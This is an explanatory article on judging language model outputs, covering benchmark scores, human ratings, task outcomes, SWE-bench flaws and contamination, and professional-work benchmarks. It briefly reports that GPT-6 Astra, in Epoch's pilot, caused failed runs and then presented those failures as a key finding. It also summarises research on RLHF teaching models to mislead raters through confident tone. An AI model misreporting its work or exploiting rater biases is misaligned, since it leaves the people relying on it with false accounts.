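# Judging the quality of language model outputs: benchmark scores, human ratings and usefulness in real tasks

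## Four ways to measure the quality of generated text

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of text and writes new text in response to requests. People use these models to answer medical questions, write code, summarise reports and draft instructions. Evaluation means finding out how good the resulting text is. Developers evaluate a new model to decide whether it improves on the last one, buyers to decide whether it is worth paying for, and researchers to learn which techniques work.

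Calling a model's answer "good" can mean that it matches an answer key, pleases a reader, leaves the person who asked feeling helped, or gets that person's task done. Evaluators have a different measure for each, because an answer that meets one of these standards may fail another.

| Measure | Who or what judges | What the judge sees | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A fixed marking rule, usually run by software | The model's answers to a fixed set of test items | As soon as the model has answered, with no user involved |
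| Separate rating | A reader who does not do the task, or a second model in that reader's place | The output, sometimes next to a rival output | After reading, without any use |
| User's own report | The person who worked with the output | The output and the experience of using it | During or after use |
| Task outcome | A check on the result, such as an answer key, a clock or an examiner | What the user achieved | Once the task is over |

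A benchmark score is the share of test items that a model gets right. It describes the model alone. A high score does not imply that the model's users will do better at real tasks, according to the glossary of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

According to Reiter's *NLG Evaluation* (2026), by 2010 most researchers who wanted human judgements had readers either score texts on a numbered scale or rank several texts. Current models write so fluently that general scores are less informative than they were, so some evaluators now ask experts to mark specific errors instead. Others have a second language model judge the text. When a judge picks the better of two outputs, the result is a preference, which developers can also use to train models.

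User reports come from people who have worked with the model themselves. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) asked people who had used models for crosswords, quiz questions and metaphors how helpful, easy or enjoyable they found the work. Users know things that an outside reader cannot, such as how often they had to reword a question. But their reports are still opinions, and someone can enjoy doing a crossword with a model while filling in the wrong words.

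A task outcome is the result of someone doing the task, such as a correct answer, the time taken, an accepted piece of work or a later exam mark. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) describes one of the first studies of this kind, which R. Michael Young published in 1999. It tested computer-written instructions by counting the mistakes people made when following them.

Lee and colleagues classify measures by whether they cover the finished output or the whole process of working with the model, whether the user or an outsider makes the judgement, and whether that judgement concerns quality or personal liking. These criteria combine in eight ways, and ordinary evaluation uses just one of them, an outsider's view of the quality of a finished output. The scheme is a good corrective, but it doesn't separate work a model does alone from work a person does with its help, a distinction that matters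 as much as who does the judging. For example, it puts the accuracy of a crossword that someone completed with a model's help in the same category as an ordinary benchmark score, because both are outside checks on finished work.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Language-technology researchers have long distinguished between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation, which is the main contrast in the table. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, defines intrinsic evaluation as judging a text by itself and extrinsic evaluation as measuring how the text affects people who are doing a task. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives the example of a program that writes weather reports for an offshore oil platform. An intrinsic evaluation would check whether the reports are correct and readable, while an extrinsic one would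 check whether they help the staff make sound decisions. Benchmark scores and separate ratings are intrinsic, and task outcomes are extrinsic. The user's own report doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it comes from someone who did the task but records only what that person thought.

The terms date from a time when the field had few established testing practices. Reiter found that none of the 25 papers at the 1990 international conference on text generation contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. In *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) reviewed existing testing and concluded that evaluators needed to take proper account of a system's tasks and settings. Their 1996 book of the same title became the usual reference for the distinction.

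Their definition was subtler than the modern one. Intrinsic criteria relate to a system's objective, and extrinsic criteria to its function within a larger "set-up", meaning the system together with the setting in which people use it. A passage from the book, reproduced in the workshop report *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, applies this to translation. For a translation program, the quality of the translation is intrinsic, and the ease with which human editors can correct it is extrinsic. If the program and editors are treated as one system, the speed at which they deliver a final translation becomes intrinsic, and whether that translation serves some further purpose, such as scanning foreign literature, is extrinsic.

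Whether an evaluation is intrinsic or extrinsic therefore depends on what counts as the subject of the test. Sparck Jones, in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994), even called a study of learning intrinsic. She imagined a program that teaches architecture students to plan houses, and treated the program and students together as the subject, so faster learning was the subject's own objective. Most later researchers treat only the text as the subject, which makes any effect on a person extrinsic. This is easier to apply, but under the older definition evaluators had to decide openly how much of the world around the model to include, and now that choice is hidden.

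### Usefulness as a difference

Suppose that 80% of the people who use a model finish their task. That figure does not show that the model was useful, because 80% might have finished without it. Usefulness is the difference an output makes to a task outcome, compared with a stated alternative:

usefulness = average outcome with the output − average outcome with the alternative

Experimenters call this difference a treatment effect, and it can be positive, zero or negative. The alternative may be no AI, an older tool or another AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for a complete claim, and claims that don't fit it usually go further than their evidence. The template has slots for the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the size of the change, the period and the alternative.

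Because usefulness is a difference of this kind, it depends first on the user, especially on what the user already knows. In *Automatic language and information processing*, Sparck Jones (2001) imagined a search engine that returns two documents with very similar paragraphs on modern laser printing, ranked fifth and tenth. Both are relevant to the query, and the standard scoring method gives credit for both, but a person who has read the fifth may learn little from the tenth. Search researchers now treat relevance and usefulness as separate measures. Dewan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* that usefulness is harder to capture because it depends so much on context.

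The task matters just as much. Sparck Jones advised looking at a system's role instead of the system itself. She pointed out that a rough English translation of Japanese document titles is good enough for someone skimming the literature, while a translated commercial contract has to keep its legal force. A translation program could therefore be very useful for skimming and worse than useless for contracts, even if the quality of its sentences is the same in both.

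### An invented example: two sets of repair instructions

The numbers in this example are invented. A model writes two sets of instructions, A and B, for the same household repair. Twenty people read both without attempting the repair, and 14 prefer A. Forty other people try the repair, 20 with each set. Eleven of those using A finish, compared with 16 of those using B.

Raters prefer A, but people get better results in the task with B. This can happen even if everyone is careful. A may be shorter and better laid out but leave out a step, which a rater who reads the instructions without following them is unlikely to notice.

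Suppose 55% of people finish a task with model A and 80% finish it with model B. Subtracting one percentage from the other gives a difference of 25 percentage points. In relative terms, B's rate is about 45% higher than A's, not 25%, because 25 is about 45% of 55. Both figures are correct, but the relative one nearly always sounds more impressive.

Those 25 points measure how much more useful B is than A for these people and this repair. The result depends on the alternative, the users and the task. Compared with a knowledgeable friend on the telephone, who gets 18 people in 20 through the job, B is 10 points worse. For professional repairers, 19 in 20 of whom would finish with either set, B has no advantage over A. For ordering the right spare part, A might be more useful than B if it has the better parts list.

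The comparison between A and B is fair only if the two groups are alike at the start. If people chose their own instructions, the more experienced might tend to choose B, and B would look better because of their skill. A randomised trial prevents this by assigning the instructions at random, so that experience, patience and good tools differ between the groups only by luck. Testing the same people before and after they receive the instructions is a weaker design, because practice alone could explain an improvement.

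Luck remains, and with 20 people in a group there is a lot of it. A confidence interval expresses how much. A 95% confidence interval is a range that an experimenter calculates by a method which, over many repetitions of the experiment, would capture the true value about 95 times in 100. For a difference between two shares, the usual approximation starts from the standard error, a measure of how far chance alone tends to shift the result:

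√(0.55 × 0.45 / 20 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 20) ≈ 0.143

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 28 points either side of the observed 25, so the interval runs from about −3 to +53 points. B might be much better than A or slightly worse. The same method puts the share of readers who prefer A between about 50% and 90%, so that result is uncertain too. If each group had 200 people and the same success rates, the interval for the difference would narrow to between 16 and 34 points, and B's lead would be hard to doubt. Small trials also miss most effects of moderate size, and the effects they do detect tend to look larger than they are.

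Correlation measures how closely two measures rise and fall together across many outputs or models. It runs from −1 to +1. At +1 the two measures rise together perfectly, at 0 they show no such tendency, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. Pearson's correlation, the most common version, uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their rank order. Comparing just two sets of instructions could only give +1 or −1, so a study of whether ratings predict outcomes needs many texts or systems. Dewan and colleagues had language models label how useful web pages had been to searchers. The best correlation with human labels was 0.48, which reflects a real tendency but leaves many pages in the wrong order.

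### Why developers rely on benchmark scores and ratings

Few evaluators measure task outcomes, mostly for practical reasons. *Neural Language Generation* (2020) notes that studies with users are slow and expensive, that their results depend on the participants' good will, and that some texts have no clear task attached to them. Belz, in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?* (2009), argued that a single experiment is often affordable, and that the real obstacle is paying for another with every new set of systems. By contrast, a developer can run a benchmark on each new version of a model, with the same items and marking rule, and compare the scores directly. Poliak, in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), quotes an earlier description of intrinsic tests as taking place in a "reproducible laboratory setting". Trials with people are harder to repeat,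 and the model may be out of date before the results are in.

Research habits reflect these incentives. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) counts papers from a leading 2025 conference on personalisation, the tailoring of outputs to individual users. Eighteen of them used a language model as a judge, and only 10 of those checked whether the judge was reliable. Two ran studies in which real users supplied the requests and judged the results, although one would expect the user's view to be indispensable in this subject. Even for benchmarks, consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments from NIST, the US standards agency.

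Benchmark scores and ratings are easier to collect than task outcomes, and it is still legitimate to use them as proxies, as other sciences often do with their own measures. Dewan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the relevance of search results correlated strongly with both usefulness and satisfaction. But researchers need to check a proxy against the outcome it stands for. Belz gives the example of cholestyramine, a drug that lowered blood cholesterol but had no effect on overall mortality.

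Her main complaint was that language technology researchers had skipped this check. They tested automatic scores by their correlation with human ratings but didn't test the ratings themselves. When a score disagreed with the raters, researchers blamed the score, so no result could count against the raters. To limit spending, she proposed running the expensive experiment once to find out which cheap measures predict how well users perform, then using those measures for routine work.

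## How benchmark scores are made, and how they differ from accepted work

To produce a benchmark score, someone chooses the test items, writes the prompts, runs the model, marks the answers and averages the marks into a single percentage. Each step makes the result easier to repeat, usually by removing something that a person doing the actual work would have to deal with. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, is a good example because experienced programmers have since reviewed both its items and its marks.

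According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the original SWE-bench drew its items from 12 open-source projects. Each item was a problem that someone had reported and a contributor had already fixed. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these items and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. This kind of selection favours problems with a precise description and a fix that software can check. Programmers also work on problems that nobody has described properly yet, and decide whether something is worth fixing.

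The choice of items also limits what a score can be said to measure. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability in its name. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compared benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to show everything in the world but has rooms for only a few arbitrary categories. They argued that a finite set of items cannot stand for "language understanding" as a whole. Whether they are right matters because researchers now use benchmarks to judge progress. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how benchmarks began as an aid to funding decisions and became the main way of judging research, so that researchers largely have to beat the best previous score to justify a new technique.

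Next, the model receives a prompt. In SWE-bench Verified, this contains the original problem report and the project's code from before the fix, so someone else has already found the problem and written it down. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested how much such preparation helps in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. They cut their prompts to 42% of the original length on average, leaving out details like where in the attached files to find a figure. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Users often need a model to work out the context itself, which is one reason a model that answers correctly when given the whole question may be much less helpful in real work.

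Running the model involves choices that readers of a score rarely see, such as which tools the model has, how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 in two set-ups on *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of freelance projects. It completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen. In METR's SWE-bench Verified comparison, described below, each model submitted one solution, and nobody commented on it or asked for changes.

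Averaging gives every item the same weight. In the first Remote Labor Index results, Grok 4 completed five projects and GPT-5 completed four, so Grok 4 has the higher score. But the human versions of GPT-5's four projects had cost $1,180, while the human versions of Grok 4's five had cost $858. An average also treats all failures alike. When experts reviewed the GPT-5 entries that had lost to a human's work in GDPval, they judged about 3% to be catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Each of these counts as one loss, the same as an entry that got the experts' most common verdict, which was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human version.

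### Three marking rules

For translations and other free text, evaluators long relied on overlap with a reference, a text that a person has written as an example of a good answer. The best-known score of this kind is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2002. It takes the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference:

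BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A simplified version that uses only single words and word pairs shows the method. Suppose the reference is "Turn off the water before removing the tap".

| Output | Matching words | Matching pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the water after removing the tap | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 0.79 |
| Shut the water off before you take out the tap | 6 of 10 | 2 of 9 | 0.37 |

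The first output scores √(7/8 × 5/7) ≈ 0.79. Neither output is shorter than the reference, so there is no length penalty. The first output scores more than twice as high as the second, although following the first would flood the kitchen and the second is correct. The full version of BLEU adds up the counts over a whole test set, which reduces the effect of some chance differences in wording, but a good paraphrase still loses points.

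In 2018 Reiter reviewed 34 papers that reported 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations. The evidence supported using BLEU as a diagnostic tool for developers of translation systems, which is what its inventors had proposed. It did not support using BLEU to evaluate other kinds of generated text, to evaluate individual texts or to test scientific hypotheses. Some researchers had also trained models on the evaluation score itself. According to *EMO* (2023), they did this because ordinary training teaches a model to predict text, while evaluators judge it by other measures, such as BLEU or ROUGE, a similar score for summaries. Training on an overlap score removes that mismatch, but it rewards the model for sharing words with a reference whether or not this helps a reader.

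Questions with a fixed correct answer avoid the problem of wording. MMLU, for example, is a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and marking it means checking which option the model picked. This takes no judgement, so two laboratories can mark the same answers and get the same result. However, every question must have one right answer that someone knows in advance. Requests for advice, plans and drafts seldom have one, and people with a real question don't usually have four options to choose from.

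Software tests allow more freedom, because a model can solve the problem in any way that works. Each SWE-bench item comes with two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set already pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which helps catch fixes that break something else. The model sees neither set, and it gets credit only if every test passes. This looks much closer to real use than overlap or multiple choice, since the code has to run. But programmers also have to read and maintain code after it passes its tests.

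### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison between the automatic marks and the standard that working programmers apply. Open-source projects have maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to merge into the official code. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The models ranged from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, where such work normally happens, and nobody told them whether a person or a model had written a change.

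Maintainers' decisions depend partly on taste, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code is bad. To account for this, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A raw rate of 34%, for example, becomes a corrected rate of 50%, which means that maintainers accept the model's changes half as often as the human-written ones. The automatic scores needed no correction because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

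On the corrected figures, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points.

The correction is reasonable, but it is based on only 47 changes. By the method used for the repair instructions above, the 68% figure has a margin of about 13 points either side, which METR's intervals don't include. A rough calculation from METR's averages suggests that if the true figure were 55%, the gap would shrink to about 17 points, which is still large. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse than they were.

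Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program, and some didn't solve the reported problem, even though they had passed every test. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed and still didn't work. The later step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were almost level on the tests, with 61 and 60 problems solved, but GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality, which matters to the people who maintain the code and which the test scores don't reflect.

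METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises, and better prompting might have fixed many of the complaints about style. It is hard to tell how much another round would have helped. METR also tried a softer standard, which counted a change as a success if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Scores were still about half the automatic ones, so many of the rejected changes were probably not close to mergeable.

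The maintainers in the study lacked the automatic checks they would normally run, but they also agreed to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The problems were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. The gap appeared to widen by almost 10 points a year, but counting only models that led the field when they came out removes most of that trend. Newer models may do better than the five in the study.

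A project accepts work by merging it, so a maintainer's decision whether to merge is closer to a task outcome than a test result is. But the decisions in this study were hypothetical. The code never went into use, and the maintainers didn't have to depend on it. METR therefore compared a benchmark score with a rating, though the right people gave that rating and they applied a realistic standard. METR adds that the gap between the two makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed programmers down in its early-2025 study.

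### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, shortly before METR's study appeared, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

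In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that were missing from the problem description. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails unless the model happens to choose that name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also check for two other faults that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

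OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so faulty ones were bound to be over-represented. But even if the other 362 problems had no faults, about 82 of the 500 would be faulty, or 16%. A model that worked only from the descriptions would then be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best scores were already close to that.

The second reason was contamination, which means that a model's training data included test items or their solutions. SWE-bench problems come from public code that many model developers use for training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each problem, in up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash returned a fix with its exact line numbers when given only the problem's identification code.

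Contamination makes the problem of faulty tests worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements that are missing from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and even a better programmer would have failed it without having seen the release notes. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later release of the software had introduced the parameter.

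OpenAI and METR found errors that push the score in opposite directions. Overly strict tests reject good code and lower the score, while thin tests accept bad code and raise it, as contamination does. METR saw little sign of excessive strictness. It had maintainers review changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid change on only one of those problems. The findings differ partly because OpenAI chose the problems where bad tests were most likely and asked whether the code worked, whereas METR's maintainers asked whether they would accept it. Even so, subtracting a fixed number of points from a SWE-bench score does not give a merge rate.

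OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because an incomplete fix can pass. Both benchmarks took their tests from real projects. People had written those tests to check one change, often after a long discussion that the problem description leaves out. The tests did that well enough, but they were never meant to define what every correct solution must do.

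### Benchmarks built from professional work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test models on real work and use human judges instead of automatic marking. For GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, based on work they had done. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that the professional made in response. For 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled human and model versions, taking over an hour per comparison on average. In October 2025, work by the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, was rated as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

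Expert judgement has its own weaknesses. GDPval graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and some could probably guess from the style which company's model they were reading. Presentation also affected their choices. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work thoroughly, and most of their instructions were about layout and formatting.

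They also worked out what a win rate might be worth in time. An average task takes a professional 404 minutes, checking a model's version takes 109, and GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%. Suppose the professional tries GPT-5 once, checks the result and redoes the whole task whenever the result falls short. GPT-5 itself needs about 5 minutes, so the expected time is:

5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

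GPT-5 produces its version about 90 times faster than a person, but by the formula's estimate, a professional using it finishes only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the professional would be slower than with no help. Nobody timed people working this way. The formula understates the benefit by assuming that a losing version is worthless, and overstates it by ignoring the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Still, it shows that a model with a respectable rating may save a professional little time.

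For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers. They include animations, floor plans, games and data visualisations, and half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare each AI version with the human one and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI version as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

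In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI versions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. GPT-5 scored 1.7%, while its win rate in GDPval that month was 39%. The freelance projects are longer than GDPval's tasks and involve much more design, audio and video. GDPval's graders also chose the better of two versions instead of judging whether a client would accept one.

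Scores have risen quickly since the launch. Less than eight months after it, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, helped by better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

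The reliability of the evaluators matters more with four projects in ten passing than it did in the first round, when nearly all failed. Evaluators agreed 94% of the time in that round, but two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about as often. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex. A new measurement of agreement at the current pass rate would be far more informative than the original one.

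GDPval and the Remote Labor Index go a long way towards fixing the problems with how benchmark items are chosen and marked, but neither involves a real user. The brief is complete from the start, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need a conversation with the client, teamwork or, like search engine optimisation, a long wait for results. GDPval's experts read a report without having to act on it, and the Remote Labor Index evaluators imagine a client's reaction, taking 11 minutes on average. The ratings therefore still come from people who don't use the work, though they are better informed than most raters. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could take over a whole job.

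Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, where it knows what it would accept. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An error like that makes a report unacceptable even if most of it is fine.

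The result looks bleaker than it is. Epoch had removed a chart-making task from the set because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once a model can do them will always consist of tasks that models fail. The same caution applies to the follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), in which none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the employee standard.

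### What benchmarks measure well

Benchmarks are still useful despite these problems. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he grants that researchers tune their models to the test and that results often fail to carry over to the real world. He argues that benchmarks nevertheless drove decades of progress because the ranking of models tends to hold up even when the scores do not.

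The evidence comes mainly from image recognition. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, also tended to do well on ImageNet, a much larger and harder set. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size, and trained the main models of the period on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed.

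Koyejo's title refers to two uses of a score. People can use it as a compass, to find which of two versions of a system is better, or as a certificate that a system is good enough to use. The image results support the first use but undermine the second, since a developer who took the old ImageNet accuracy as an absolute measure would have been wrong by more than ten points. Similarly, METR does not object to using SWE-bench Verified to compare models, only to reading a score of 60% as 60% of real problems solved.

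With language models, even the rankings may be unreliable. The ImageNet models had all learned from the same training images, but today's developers train on different and mostly undisclosed collections of text. One model may therefore have had far more practice at the tested task than another. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who has prepared better for the exam. He proposes giving every model the same preparation on similar tasks before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version of this that needs no extra training data. Models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical problems, but the rankings became much more alike after equal preparation. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from differences in practice rather than mathematical ability.

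Combining many tests into one ranking causes a further problem, because adding weak models can change the order of the leading ones. Hardt compares this to an election in which each test is a voter and each model is a candidate. This problem may be why Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says he thinks benchmarks are broken but fixable, a harsher view than his defence of the older ones suggests.

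One way to improve the certificate is to use judgements that people already make for their own purposes. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* gives the example of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. It suggests that models could also submit work to conferences, law reviews and short-story contests. Those would be real decisions to accept or reject the work, whereas the merge decisions in METR's study were hypothetical.

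Even a perfect ranking of models would not compare them with using no model, which is often the comparison that matters most for usefulness. Users of the best of ten models may still spend more time checking its output than it saves them. Koyejo points out that a company can run a pilot to find this out, and that a developer who misreads a score mostly wastes its own money. A regulator often has to decide before anyone has used the system, and if the score is misleading, the harm falls on people who had no part in the test.

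## What people reward when they rate answers

Requests for advice or a draft rarely have an answer key, so developers ask people to rate the answers. These ratings determine which model leads a public ranking, and developers also train new models on them, so it matters why people prefer one answer to another.

### How votes become a ranking

Raters either score answers on a scale or choose between them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used a scale from 1 to 5. Paid crowdworkers saw two answers at a time, imagined they had sent the request themselves, and judged by whatever criteria they thought important. A scale can show that both answers are bad, but one person's 4 may be another's 3. A comparison avoids this inconsistency because the rater only says which answer is better. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by comparisons. Visitors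 type a request, read answers from two models and vote.

To turn votes on many different pairs into one ranking, evaluators usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each language model a score, s, and assumes that the chance of winning a vote depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Software then finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. A's odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and B's odds of 1.5 to 1 to a gap of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Adding them puts A about 1.50 above C, so the formula predicts that A would beat C in 82% of votes, although nobody has compared the two. If voters did compare them and A won only 60%, no three scores would fit all the votes exactly, and the software would return the scores that fit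 best overall.

Leaderboards often convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess. A model that leads another by 100 points on this scale wins 64% of the votes between them, so even a clear leader can lose more than a third of its votes against the runner-up. Only the differences between scores matter, so the ranking doesn't measure whether any of the models is good or safe.

### How votes become a training target

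*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers train models on such votes, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First they train a reward model to predict which answer people would choose, typically using the Bradley–Terry formula again, but with a score for each answer instead of each model. Then the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

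Rating errors do more damage in training than on a leaderboard. If raters tend to prefer confident answers to equally correct but tentative ones, a confident model gains a few places in a ranking. In training, the reward model learns to score confidence highly, and the main model becomes more confident whether or not it is right more often. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how the reward model scores it. Training directly raises only the reward model's score.

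### Length and formatting

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people say they want with what they reward. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much various qualities mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers on a scale from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening request, so the researchers could compare one person's ratings of different answers to the same request.

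Participants said that helpfulness and factual accuracy mattered most, rating the importance of each at nearly 90 out of 100 on average. The survey had no question about length, but of the 12 features that Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. Answers that were one standard deviation longer (roughly the typical difference between answers to the same request) scored 5.6 points higher, with the other features and the model held constant. Answers scored 1.9 points higher for the same increase in lists and headings, and 2.1 points lower for the same increase in refusals or disclaimers. Words of caution had almost no association with ratings.

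The higher ratings for longer answers don't prove that people were rewarding padding, because a longer answer may contain more of what they need. Later in the conversations, when participants rated pairs of answers from the same model, the length effect was smaller, at 1.8 points. The models were from late 2023 and the median answer had only 57 words, so the effect may not continue at the length of a modern report. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length only until answers became repetitive.

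Whether people rewarded the qualities they had called important depends on how those qualities are measured. Chen and colleagues first used simple features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for factual content. People who cared more about a quality did not, on average, give more weight to its stand-in, but they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had judged strong on that quality. Participants also judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, so a rater may try to reward accuracy and end up rewarding length. Concrete requests were a better guide than general priorities to how much weight people gave length, since those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave it less.

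### Confident tone

To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or with authority, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in each answer. The crowdworkers could check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then checked a sample of about 300 answers themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Share with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Share with a factual error, according to the researchers |
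|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages come from only about 60 answers for each tone, so their differences between tones could be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance. The researchers also knew their own hypothesis, and they call their marks a useful but not unbiased estimate.

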